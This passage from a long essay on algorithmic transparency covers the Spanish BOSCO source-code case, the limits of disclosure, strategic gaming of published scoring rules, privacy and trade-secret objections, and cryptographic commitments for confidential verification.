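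Supporters of publication want anyone to be able to examine systems that make decisions about people. Their proposal goes further than the ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, which entitles a customer to an explanation of her own rating, and further than letting a regulator inspect the system in confidence. They argue that power needs public justification, that outsiders find errors that insiders miss or hide, and that people who expect scrutiny take more care. Each argument rests on a different assumption, and the arguments do not all support publishing the same material.

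### Power that needs public justification

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale complained that credit bureaus, search engines and banks record in detail what people do, while trade secrecy, complexity and deliberate obfuscation keep people from learning how the companies use those records. The resulting ratings and rankings help determine who gets a loan, a job or an audience. Pasquale thought that companies with so much influence over people's lives should be as open as citizens expect a government to be.

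The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computers to make decisions about others exercise power over them, and that good results are not enough to make that power acceptable. The right people must hold it, and they must follow proper procedures. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to work out whether these conditions are met. They cannot do that unless the powerful can explain their decisions, including the software behind them.

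Lazar's duty is owed to the whole community, while Vredenburgh's right protects individuals who need to plan and object. A lender could accurately explain to each refused applicant why she was turned down, and the public still couldn't tell whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

The democratic argument assumes that citizens must be able to do the checking themselves, but democracies often delegate it. A tax office may keep its method for choosing which returns to inspect secret from the public and explain it privately to auditors. Citizens who know that the auditors are independent and see everything arguably have good reason to trust the office without reading its rules. Pasquale himself favoured "qualified transparency", which would reveal some details only to regulators or trusted experts. Lazar requires an explanation that competent people can follow, and a file of weights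 is not one. The democratic argument therefore strongly supports publishing the rules and reasons of powerful institutions, but gives weaker support to publishing everything they have. It is also stronger for a welfare office, which poor people cannot avoid, than for one lender among fifty.

### Many readers

The epistemic argument owes much to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The programmer Eric Raymond summed it up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A system's builders tend to share the assumptions that led to its errors, and may have reasons to keep quiet about the errors they find. Outsiders bring different assumptions and additional facts, such as a widow's knowledge that she qualifies for a benefit she was refused by an automated system.

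If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n readers notices it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for five readers and 87% for two hundred. The case for openness therefore depends on publication attracting many competent readers, and on the error being visible in what they read. If nobody can tell from a network's weights how it treats widows, each reader's chance is close to zero, and adding readers barely raises the overall chance.

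Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The faulty code had been public for about two years, but almost everyone who could have checked it could assume that somebody else was doing so. OpenSSL mattered to banks and programmers all over the world. A program that awards a welfare benefit in one country has far fewer potential readers, and some of them may be looking for weaknesses to exploit.

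### The expectation of being watched

In 1913 the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, writing about bankers, called electric light "the most efficient policeman". On this view, publication does good even if nobody reads what an institution publishes, as long as its staff think somebody might. Suppose that a thorough check of a program would cost an agency €5,000 and that public exposure of an error would cost it €100,000. The check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of exposure by more than five percentage points. Few agencies would expect the chance of exposure to be that high for a program that outsiders cannot see.

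Public scrutiny works only if exposure has consequences for the institution. Officials who have seen colleagues ignore transparency rulings have little reason to fear the next one. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that monitors public bodies, documented more than a thousand such rulings that Spanish authorities failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, including 324 in central government.

Even people who fear exposure may take care only over what others can see. A ministry that has to publish its code can move an awkward threshold into a settings file, leave it to a clerk's discretion, or stop writing down why it chose the number. Deterrence also depends on timing. Publishing a program years after it was written is too late to make its programmers more careful, though it may affect how the ministry builds the next one.

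### BOSCO

All three arguments appear in a Spanish case about a discount on electricity bills. The case produced the strongest judicial statement so far in favour of opening public software. The discount, the *bono social*, is meant for vulnerable households. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the Supreme Court's judgment, sets out how it works. A household qualifies if its income falls below a limit, which rises with household size and with circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income. The discount is 35% of the energy charge, or 50% for the most vulnerable.

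Since November 2017 a government program called BOSCO has decided who meets these conditions. A customer applies to her electricity company, which enters her details. BOSCO checks them against official databases and reports that she qualifies, that she does not, or that the check is inconclusive. The company must follow the result. It never sees her income or whether she has suffered domestic violence, which protects her privacy. But when BOSCO rejects an application, it gives no reasons, and the customer has no other way to get them.

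The government made existing recipients reapply by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* puts the number of applicants who received the discount at about 1.5 million, compared with 2.4 million under the previous scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. It was published by the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to release their code. These numbers are weak evidence against BOSCO because the new rules were stricter and many eligible people may never have applied. Civio itself had warned that nearly two million households would miss out unless the government simplified the process and explained it properly.

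Better evidence came from people who contacted Civio after BOSCO refused them. One was a retired widow who, according to FSFE, was entitled to the discount because of her status even though her income was above the limit. BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio had also built an online calculator with Spain's market regulator so that people could check their entitlement against the regulations and compare the result with BOSCO's answer.

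On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that hears such disputes. The ministry then objected that disclosure would endanger national and public security, expose personal data and let others copy software that the state owned. It also argued that source code was not public information, because a program was neither "content" nor a "document".

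In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It found that the ministry had barely argued the security point, but it accepted the intellectual property claim. The ministry handed over a description of what BOSCO did and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* recounts that the newsroom used these documents to show that the system contained errors, which it reported to the government. Civio later told the courts that BOSCO had refused widows the discount and demanded from large families a form of consent that the law did not require.

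Civio sued for access to the code and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge in Madrid held that the design documents already showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and dismissed the alleged errors as unfounded. The judge reasoned that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge the refusal itself, since its legality depended on the regulations, not the software. The judge also accepted a government expert's warning that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to access databases of disabled people and victims of violence.

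The National Court upheld that decision in April 2024. It relied on the same expert, who had also said that intruders might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or use its public image to commit fraud. The two courts ordered Civio to pay a total of €3,500 in costs. By then the Transparency Council no longer opposed disclosure, and the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

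### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code. It rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO's code is the regulation translated into a programming language and so, like other official texts, has no copyright. The Court held that BOSCO is a tool and that the state owns the copyright. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that purpose counts for little when a public body has written a program to carry out a public task and does not compete with anyone. The mere risk of misuse was not enough to justify keeping the code secret.

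The Court could not reopen questions of fact, so it had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure creates security risks, but it objected to the conclusion they drew from that finding. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The Court answered that if a danger common to all programs were a sufficient reason to refuse, nobody could ever obtain the code of any program. Spanish law requires a weighing of interests in each case, which the lower courts had not done. BOSCO's code also contained no personal data, and its designers could anticipate most of the risks and build in protection against them.

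The Court used both the deterrent and the epistemic argument here. The prospect of disclosure encourages a ministry to take more care over security, and independent readers may find weaknesses early enough for someone to fix them. The Court described both the benefits and the risks as potential, and cited no evidence that readers had made any particular program safer. It raised the benefits to show that the government's speculation did not settle the matter.

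The Court thought the public interest in BOSCO unusually strong. The program gives a result without reasons, and because it is automatic, one mistake affects everyone in the same position. Spain had no independent authority to supervise such programs, so citizens could not leave the checking to an inspector. A description of what BOSCO does was not enough, because only the code would let anyone compare the program with the law exactly and in detail. The Court connected these points to what it called digital democracy, in which public authorities must explain their algorithms so that citizens can understand them, monitor them and take part in public affairs. Lazar's publicity requirement is very similar.

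Civio wrote that the judgment applies to "any, any algorithm" that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The Court was more cautious, stating as a general rule that transparency may require access to source code "en ocasiones" (on some occasions). It relied heavily on the facts that BOSCO decides about a social right and that the state wrote it. If Spain set up an effective supervisor, one of the Court's reasons would disappear. The precedent binds only Spanish authorities. FSFE contrasts it with a Dutch case in which the court let parliament withhold the code of an app that streams its debates. FSFE also notes that French law has treated source code as a releasable government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access.

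The judgment also does not require publication. The Court suggested that the state could reduce the risk to its copyright by forbidding Civio to circulate the code or by imposing a duty of confidentiality, though the final order contains no such condition. If the ministry handed over the code on those terms, Civio could examine it and report what it found, but nobody else could check the report against the code. That would be closer to inspection by a trusted outsider than to public scrutiny, although under Spanish law anybody may make the same request without giving a reason.

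### After the judgment

Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after asking for it, and made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation, described a €25,000 grant for the next stage. According to Vink (2026) in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Civio will use the judgment to request other algorithms, including some from the social security and public employment services, record agencies' arguments against releasing them, and choose two or three cases to take to court. Vink does not say whether the ministry has handed over BOSCO's code.

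The case is therefore better evidence for a legal principle than for the benefits of reading code. Applicants' complaints and the design documents revealed the errors that Civio reported in 2019. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, these errors had prevented eligible people from receiving the discount. Finding them took a small organisation with a lawyer, knowledge of the regulations and the patience to keep asking, rather than a crowd of readers. Someone could reasonably conclude that governments should publish specifications and test results but keep the code private.

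Civio answers that it needs the code to verify the rest of the program. Design documents describe what programmers meant to build, and the finished program may do something else. Citron's Colorado case, in which programmers altered the rules as they coded them, shows that the worry is realistic. As a fallback, Civio had also asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. The connections to tax and social security databases, which worried the government's expert most, could then have stayed secret. The first court refused to consider this request because Civio had raised it too late, and the Supreme Court did not need to consider it because it granted access to the whole program.

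### From written rules to learned models

BOSCO does not use machine learning. People wrote its rules, so its code states its criteria. Suppose that a regulation grants a discount to households below an income limit and to all large families, and the program reads:

if income ≤ limit, then "qualifies"; otherwise "does not qualify"

Someone who compares the code with the regulation can see that the programmer forgot the large families. She can also tell which households the mistake will affect before any of them apply, without using any personal data.

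Now suppose the ministry trains a neural network on past decisions by its officials. The code describes how to fit and run the network but doesn't mention large families or widows. If officials often refused widows by mistake, the network will probably learn to refuse them too, although no line of the code departs from the regulation. The mistake is in the weights, where a reader cannot see it, and in the old records the network learned from.

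Much of the Supreme Court's reasoning would still apply to such a network, which would also give results without reasons and repeat its mistakes on a large scale. A general warning about security would still not justify secrecy. If anything, the public would have a stronger interest in the network, because nobody could write an accurate specification of what it had learned. But the Court ordered disclosure so that Civio could compare the program with the law, and reading a network's code would not allow that comparison.

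The Court's other reasons are also weaker when applied to learned models. It could dismiss concerns about personal data because BOSCO's code contains none, but training records contain a great deal. It gave little weight to copyright because the state had written BOSCO for its own use, but public bodies often buy learned models from companies that compete in a market and could claim real losses from disclosure.

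A court that followed the purpose of the BOSCO judgment might therefore order a ministry to disclose different things about a learned model, such as error rates for widows and large families, the make-up of the training data, or a way for outsiders to run the model on invented cases, as journalists did with a welfare-fraud model from Rotterdam. The judgment offers some support for this, since it cites a 2022 Spanish equality law that directs public bodies to promote safeguards covering an algorithm's training data and possible discriminatory effects, where technically feasible.

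In 2025 Civio investigated software that judges from an image whether a mole is cancerous. It found that the system misses one melanoma in three, mistakes one harmless mole in five for cancer, and had been trained almost entirely on images of white people. A patient or a health minister can act on those findings, and none of them depends on reading source code.

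## The case that total visibility is unhelpful

Civio's findings about the melanoma software would be just as useful if nobody ever read its code. Critics of total visibility, which means publishing a system's code, weights, data and records to everybody, go further. They claim that seeing a system doesn't enable people to understand or control it, and that publishing everything does harm. These claims are separate and sometimes conflict. A refused applicant may learn nothing from a million published weights, and publishing them may hurt nobody, but the lender's three-term formula is easy to exploit because it is easy to understand.

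### Ten limits of transparency

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the best-known source for the first claim. It lists ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithmic systems. Nine describe how a step between disclosure and consequences can fail, and the tenth is that transparency can be harmful.

Technical complexity and change over time can both limit the useful information there is to release. A system can be so complex that even its builders can't explain its decisions. Systems also change. If the lender refits its model every month, an applicant refused in March who studies the version published in June may be studying a rule the lender never applied to her. The lender can fix this fairly easily by keeping every version and recording which one produced each decision. It has no such remedy for complexity, although it can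 still count its refusals.

An organisation can hide a fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. Suppose the lender publishes 200,000 pages of records, one of which shows that managers knew the model was refusing reliable widows. Someone reading fifty pages an hour would need 4,000 hours, about two working years, to read them all. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) notes that such flooding can be accidental or deliberate, and uses the accounting scholar David Heald's term "nominal transparency" for information that is available but that its audience cannot use. Even *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which supports disclosure and scores AI companies on how much they disclose, concedes that companies can treat it as a game in which the aim is to avoid sharing anything valuable. Defenders can reply that readers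 can divide up the work, and that search software and language models have made flooding less effective. A legal duty to answer specific questions, such as how many widows the lender refused, would help more, because software cannot find a fact that the organisation left out.

Ananny and Crawford also observe that professionals protect their authority by controlling what outsiders see, and that debates about transparency present a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. Specifying what an organisation must disclose, and to whom, avoids that choice. Common standards for disclosure would limit the professionals' discretion. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a study of gig workers and the platforms they drive for, reports that without such standards, companies choose for themselves how to measure what they disclose.

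Disclosure may not reach anyone with the power to act on it, and it tends to rely on individuals to find the information, interpret it and protect themselves. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that this can shift accountability onto users and give them a false sense of control. The technology researcher danah boyd told a meeting at the European Parliament that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope", as recorded in *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016). Demanding openness also carries a political risk, because campaigners who ask a court to publish its sentencing software may seem to accept that software should have a role in sentencing. Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, report that Frank Pasquale, who had done much to popularise the demand for openness, later questioned whether it might make matters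 worse.

A defender of transparency can accept all of this and still want publication, because people with power often don't know what is going on until somebody tells them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies for transparency, agrees that citizens with little time cannot replace regulators, but adds that openness can bypass corrupt official audits where regulation is weak. The argument from power therefore supports creating a regulator, and it counts against publication only if politicians offer publication as a substitute for one.

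At the last link, disclosure may not produce the reaction its supporters expect. Ananny and Crawford point out that it does not necessarily build trust, but that seems a weak objection, since a lender that publishes a high error rate deserves to lose some trust. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson complains in *Transparency is not binary* (2021) that governments ask her how to make people trust AI, when in her view "No one should trust AI." It is more troubling that people may learn the facts and nothing changes. GSDRC's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, a summary of Jonathan Fox's article, gives the example of American farm subsidies. Campaigners won impressive press coverage for the subsidy figures, yet payments to large agricultural companies rose.

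The remaining limit is that transparency can put seeing ahead of understanding, which Bates and colleagues treat as central to the argument. When they tried to write plain accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service, they had trouble getting information that the organisations held, were unsure about some of what they did get, and found the work expensive. They still follow Ananny and Crawford in treating the limits as "openings", and propose stronger legal rights to information, as well as funding for the people who have to explain it.

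### What source code leaves out

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. They consider it unnecessary because cryptographic methods can prove certain facts about a program without revealing it.

Critics argue that total visibility is insufficient for oversight. Most people cannot read code, and even experts often fail to predict from the text what a program will do. More skill would not entirely solve this, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output, such as a refusal. Programmers can avoid this problem by writing a program so that they can prove particular facts about it, but they have to plan for that from the start.

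In machine learning, the training code doesn't contain the rule that people want to examine. A lender's training code would be identical whether a missed payment lowered an applicant's score by four points or forty.

A program's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Other software on the same machine can interfere with it, and its results may depend on the time, the files it finds or the hardware. Suppose the lender's program calculates years at address by subtracting the date an applicant moved in from the date on the computer's clock. If the clock is a year slow, every applicant loses two points, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

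Finally, outsiders cannot tell whether the published program is the one that ran, since the lender could publish one and use another. Kroll and colleagues note that publishing a log of the program's actions does not solve this, because outsiders cannot be sure that the log is accurate. The problem is worst when the program makes random choices. If a tax office inspects one return in fifty at random, the probability that it picks a particular taxpayer three years running is 1 in 125,000. A taxpayer who is picked three times may well suspect that an official has singled her out. But in a country with ten million taxpayers, about eighty people would have the same experience by chance, and she cannot learn from the code whether she is one of them.

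Defenders can reasonably reply that when a rule involves no chance, an applicant can check her score by putting her own details into the published formula. If she gets 10 and the lender reported 6, the lender used either different data or a different rule, and she has a definite complaint. With the weights and some help, she could check a neural network's score in the same way. But a customer whom a clerk accepted with a score of 8 has no reason to report it, and nobody can detect discrimination from a single case. Detecting either problem requires records covering many people.

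The objections are strong against publishing the training code of a learned model, but much weaker against publishing a program like BOSCO, whose rules people wrote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that efforts to open up the algorithms governments use have moved away from source code and data.

### The need for a critical audience

Even accurate and complete information is useful only if people read it. Kemper and Kolkman argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, by which they mean people who are well informed, interested and prepared to find fault. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models used in government and industry.

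One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers released it as open source so that anyone could explore the details, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. Apparently the words "open source" made the model more credible, although hardly anyone had checked it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of the developers' impressions, with no count of challenges before and after the release.

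Experts can be uncritical as well. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British model of pensions. The office used a similar kind of simulation itself, which made it well qualified to review the model but unlikely to ask whether this was the right kind of model. One of Pensim2's developers reported having no idea how the original builders had arrived at some of its numbers. If people who work on a model every day don't understand all of it, outsiders will probably understand less. Outsiders may also be too slow, since an organisation can replace a model before they finish studying it.

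Kemper and Kolkman show that publication can fail for lack of readers. That is a reason to fund readers, but less clearly a reason not to publish, because critical audiences sometimes form only once there is something to read, and they can be as small as Civio. Bryson thinks transparency requires both comprehensible information and a population able to follow at least part of it, and that public education can make the information easier to present. But publication does not automatically produce critical readers or an educated public. A government that publishes a model and cites its openness as evidence of quality, without knowing whether anyone has examined it, may be worse informed than one that has published nothing and knows its model is unchecked.

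### How applicants can game a published rule

The harm that organisations mention most often is gaming, which means changing what a system measures in order to get a better result, without changing what the measure stands for. The lender's refused applicant, with two years at her address, two accounts and one missed payment, scored 6 and needs 10. The published formula tells her that each account is worth three points, so she opens two more and keeps them in order. Her score is now

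2 × 2 + 3 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 12

and the lender accepts her. Her income, debts and habits are exactly what they were, so she is no more able to repay. If many applicants do this, the number of accounts will stop predicting repayment, and the lender will either lose money or charge everyone more.

In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues turned this problem into a mathematical game, which they called strategic classification. The decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule. Each applicant then sees the rule and may alter her features at a cost. If her real features are x, she presents whatever features y give her the largest value of

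benefit of the decision on y − cost of changing x to y

The decision-maker wants its decisions on applicants' altered features to match the correct decisions on their real ones, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for how applicants will respond. Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal rule for one natural class of cost functions. They also showed that for cost functions in general, finding even an approximate solution is computationally intractable.

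Suppose a loan is worth €100 to every applicant, and opening an account costs €30 in fees and trouble. Applicants would then open at most three accounts to get the loan, so gaming can add at most nine points to a score. The lender therefore raises its threshold from 10 to 19, which only applicants with a real score of 10 or more can reach. It now accepts the same people as it did before anyone gamed the rule, without keeping anything secret.

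However, this solution hurts reliable borrowers. Someone with a real score of 10 now has to spend €90 on three accounts that she doesn't need. If some applicants face fees of €60 per account, they will open one at most. One of them with a real score of 14 can then reach only 17, so the lender refuses her even though she was comfortably above the original threshold. A published rule can therefore be robust against gaming and still be unfair to people who cannot afford to game it.

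### When gaming is a real threat

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming. Decision-makers rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things they cannot observe. People can game a proxy only if it is loosely connected to what it stands for and they can change it in practice. Even then, gaming does social harm only if it leads to a worse decision. These conditions hold for some parts of the lender's formula but not others.

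| Feature | What an applicant can do about it | Is gaming a real threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Years at address | Wait, or lie about the date | Little, if the lender checks the date |
| Accounts in good standing | Open more this month | Yes, because new accounts are cheap and do not make her more reliable |
| Past missed payments | Correct mistakes in the record | No, because corrections make the score more accurate |
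| Future missed payments | Pay on time | No, because the lender wants her to do this |

The lender could therefore publish the weights on missed payments and years at address with little risk, and keep the weight on accounts confidential. Better still, it could give new accounts no points until they had been open for two years. Cofone and Strandburg emphasise that decision-makers can often choose between keeping a weak proxy secret and investing in a better one. Secrecy may be cheaper for them even when a better proxy would be better for everybody else. Those who keep the weak proxy can then cite its weakness as a reason not to disclose it.

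Some information is almost impossible to game. Cofone and Strandburg describe a hypothetical parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence, because rearrests are easier to count. A prisoner can't do anything about that substitution, so telling her about it carries no risk, but the public can debate whether it is acceptable. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations should generally disclose what their models are trying to predict.

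The threat is much more serious when the people being examined are determined adversaries who can easily change their behavior. If a gang learns that the police are watching its usual meeting place, it can meet somewhere else, and a very accurate predictor immediately becomes useless. The same is probably true of rules for spotting stolen credit cards or choosing passengers to search. Reddit published most of its code but withheld the part that protects its voting system from automated manipulation.

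Gaming also requires people to work out what to change, and Cofone and Strandburg expect the complexity of machine-learning models to make this harder. Even so, the objection that nobody can learn anything from a million weights is compatible with the objection that cheats would exploit them, because cheats can use a computer instead of understanding the model themselves. Given the weights, a program can try thousands of small changes to an application and report the smallest one that reverses the decision. Publishing the weights of a complex network may therefore help someone who wants to beat the system more than someone who wants to know whether it is fair.

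Secrecy does not end gaming, however. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe a business model of selling gaming as a service, and object that it favours people who can pay. Publication would at least give everybody the same information. In *The right to game AI-systems*, the legal researcher Freyja van den Boom goes further and argues that people should have a right to game automated systems in insurance, health and welfare as a form of resistance. Her argument is most convincing when the system is wrong about the person. If the applicant's missed payment was her bank's mistake, her two extra accounts got her a loan that the lender should have given her anyway. The argument is less convincing when an unreliable borrower does the same and other customers pay for the default.

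### Private data and trade secrets

Publishing training data can expose the people in it, even if the organisation removes their names. Suppose the lender's records include date of birth, sex and postal district, and one district has 5,000 adults. Sixty years of birth dates and two sexes give nearly 44,000 combinations. If people are spread evenly over them, about nine in ten adults will have a combination that is unique in the district. A neighbour who knows a woman's date of birth could then look up her missed payments. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) describes this risk as especially serious in finance and medicine.

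The damage is also hard to undo. Once someone has a copy of the information, its original holder has no technical means of controlling what happens to that copy, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) calls the copy problem. Even a court that can order a lender to stop using an unfair rule cannot recall a dataset from everyone who has downloaded it.

Withholding the training data may not keep it private, because models can memorise parts of it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and picked out passages that it seemed to have memorised. They recovered hundreds of passages of training text this way, including one person's name, address and telephone number. Releasing a model's weights therefore risks releasing some of its training data, but so does letting the public use the model, as chatbot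 companies already do.

Privacy is a decisive reason not to publish raw records about identifiable borrowers, but it is a weak objection to other kinds of disclosure. The lender can publish how many records it used, what they contained, which groups were under-represented and how often it refused people in each group, as long as no group is so small that the totals identify someone. It can also publish the formula, because the three weights reveal nothing about any individual.

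The trade secrecy objection is different because disclosure harms the organisation itself. The lender learned how much a missed payment should count by making thousands of loans and losing money on some of them. A competitor who reads the formula gets that knowledge for free. If lenders can all copy each other, they have little reason to pay for a better model. *Rideshare Transparency* adds that compulsory disclosure could lead competing companies to adopt similar pricing, which would leave customers with less choice.

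Companies have used this objection successfully. Cofone and Strandburg report that when the American organisation Consumers Union sought the scoring models of AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm, the insurers won by arguing that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality was in the public interest. Customers therefore could not find out how the insurers calculated scores that affected what customers paid.

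One reply is that most of what the public needs is of little use to competitors. A rival lender cannot build a model from a table of refusal rates. Another is that the claim to secrecy weakens when a company does the work of government. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) quotes a warning from the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman about a "corporate capture of public power". If a welfare office buys a secret model, the supplier is in effect making policy that voters cannot examine. The office could require disclosure in the contract and pay a higher price if necessary. Where a secret does have commercial value, the company could show it only to an authority or a court, the option that the Court of Justice chose for Dun & Bradstreet.

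### Experts who must justify themselves in public

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency encourages deception, because people who know the public will read their reasons write down reasons the public will accept. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who cannot or will not invent a justification may do something worse and act only on reasons that non-experts can follow. We rely on experts because they understand things we don't, so Nguyen concludes that public transparency can deprive them of much of their expertise.

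Suppose a loan officer has spent twenty years lending to fishing families. She can often tell from the way a borrower talks about a bad season whether he will recover from it, but she couldn't write down how she knows. Her bank then decides to publish the reason for every decision. On O'Neill's account, she keeps using her judgement but records a respectable reason, such as the borrower's savings. On Nguyen's, she lends according to savings instead and turns away some good borrowers.

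Nguyen's argument applies to machine learning through the people who build models and decide when to override them. A team that expects hostile newspaper coverage may leave out an input that predicts well but sounds strange. Staff may stop correcting a model's mistakes if a score is easier to defend in public than a hunch.

But what the loan officer takes for expertise may be prejudice, such as a liking for people who talk as her father did. Outsiders cannot tell the difference from her account of herself, and she may not be able to either. Nguyen acknowledges this problem and thinks that transparency does root out corruption and bias. In his view, we need both transparency and trust in experts, and there is no painless way to combine them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) likewise treats his argument as a drawback to weigh against transparency's benefits. It holds that transparency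 is still worth demanding because it helps people control their own lives.

The bank could reduce the conflict by publishing how many of the officer's borrowers repaid, compared with her colleagues' borrowers. This would test her judgement without requiring her to put it into words. She could also explain difficult cases to other experienced lenders, who would understand more of her reasons than the public would and would be harder to fool. Nguyen's argument is therefore much stronger against making experts justify each decision to everybody than against making them answer to people who know the work.

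### Full access for overseers, less for the public

De Laat reaches a similar position by a different argument. He starts from the assumption that organisations should disclose everything to everyone, and tests it against four objections: loss of privacy, gaming, damage to competition, and the difficulty of interpreting the models. He concludes that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should have full access to systems based on machine learning, and that giving the public the same access is normally unwise.

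De Laat makes an exception for websites that rank hotels or restaurants by adding up customers' ratings. A hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, which is what guests want. The reviews are meant to be public, travellers have little reason to trust a secret ranking, and anyone can follow a weighted sum. Owners may still buy fake reviews, but they can do that without seeing the formula. De Laat distinguishes between measuring a quality directly, as a review of the food does, and using an indicator to predict something else, as a lender does when it predicts repayment from credit history. This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's distinction between tight and loose proxies.

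De Laat thinks overseers need to see how an organisation collected its data, built the model and used it, because a fault at one stage may have its cause in an earlier one. If the lender's model refuses too many women, it may be because a clerk labelled the old cases unfairly. He mentions other scholars' suggestions for who might oversee these systems, including branches of government, expert panels, non-governmental organisations, and a safety agency for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He would also prefer models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate, since an inspector with full access to a neural network would find its million weights as hard to interpret as anyone else would.

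De Laat's position is convincing for borrowers' records and for the rules that banks use to catch fraud, where publication could do serious harm and an inspector could still find most of the faults. But his four objections do not apply equally to every part of a system. A lender could publish what its model predicts, what information the model uses and its error rates for different groups, without giving the public full access. This would expose no individual borrower and give applicants little to exploit, and most readers could understand it. Cofone and Strandburg would go further and publish any part of a rule that people cannot game.

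De Laat's arrangement also depends on having good overseers. Spain had no independent supervisor for BOSCO, which was one of the Supreme Court's reasons for giving the code to Civio. A supervisor with full access also becomes another powerful body with private information. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* calls this the recursive oversight problem, because somebody then has to oversee the overseer. Bates and colleagues describe one response, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's call for "second-order transparency" about the system of oversight itself. In the lender's case, a regulator could publish which models it had inspected, what faults it had found and whether the lender had corrected them, while keeping the borrowers' records private.

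## The case for testing and confidential inspection instead of publication

De Laat would let overseers see everything about a lender's model and the public very little. Some writers think confidential inspection is better than publication, not just a compromise to protect privacy and trade secrets. They argue that accountability depends on getting reliable evidence to a body with power over the lender, such as an inspector who can suspend its lending. A published file may not be reliable evidence, because readers cannot tell whether the lender used it.

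### Sealing a rule without revealing it

To address the doubt they raised about published programs, Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations prove "procedural regularity". An organisation meets this standard if it settled its rule before knowing whom the rule would affect, applied the same rule to everyone, and can reproduce every decision from the rule and the data.

Their basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender takes the file containing its formula and threshold, adds a long random number as a key, and runs both through a standard function that produces a short string of characters. It prints the string in a newspaper before it considers any applications. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string, and the lender cannot find a different file and key that give the same string. If a court later orders the lender to hand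 over the file and key, the court can run the function itself and check that the result matches the printed string.

The random key is essential for a rule this simple. If every weight is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 50, there are only 472,311 possible rules. Without the key, a competitor's computer could quickly try them all until one gave the published string.

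A commitment alone does not assure a refused applicant that the lender used the sealed rule on her, so Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits to the rule, the applicant's data and its decision. It then provides a proof, which anyone with a computer can check, that the sealed rule applied to the sealed data gives the sealed decision.

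It may seem impossible to prove anything about numbers that nobody can see, but the lender's formula allows a simple version. With some types of commitment, anyone can add sealed numbers together to get a sealed total, without opening any of them. Suppose the lender publishes its weights, 2, 3 and −4, each sealed separately. The applicant knows her own record, so she adds up two copies of the sealed weight for years at address, two copies of the one for accounts and one copy of the one for missed payments. She now has a sealed number, which is

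2 × 2 + 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 6

The lender opens only this total. She learns that her score was 6 and that it came from the weights the lender had committed to, but she does not learn the weights.

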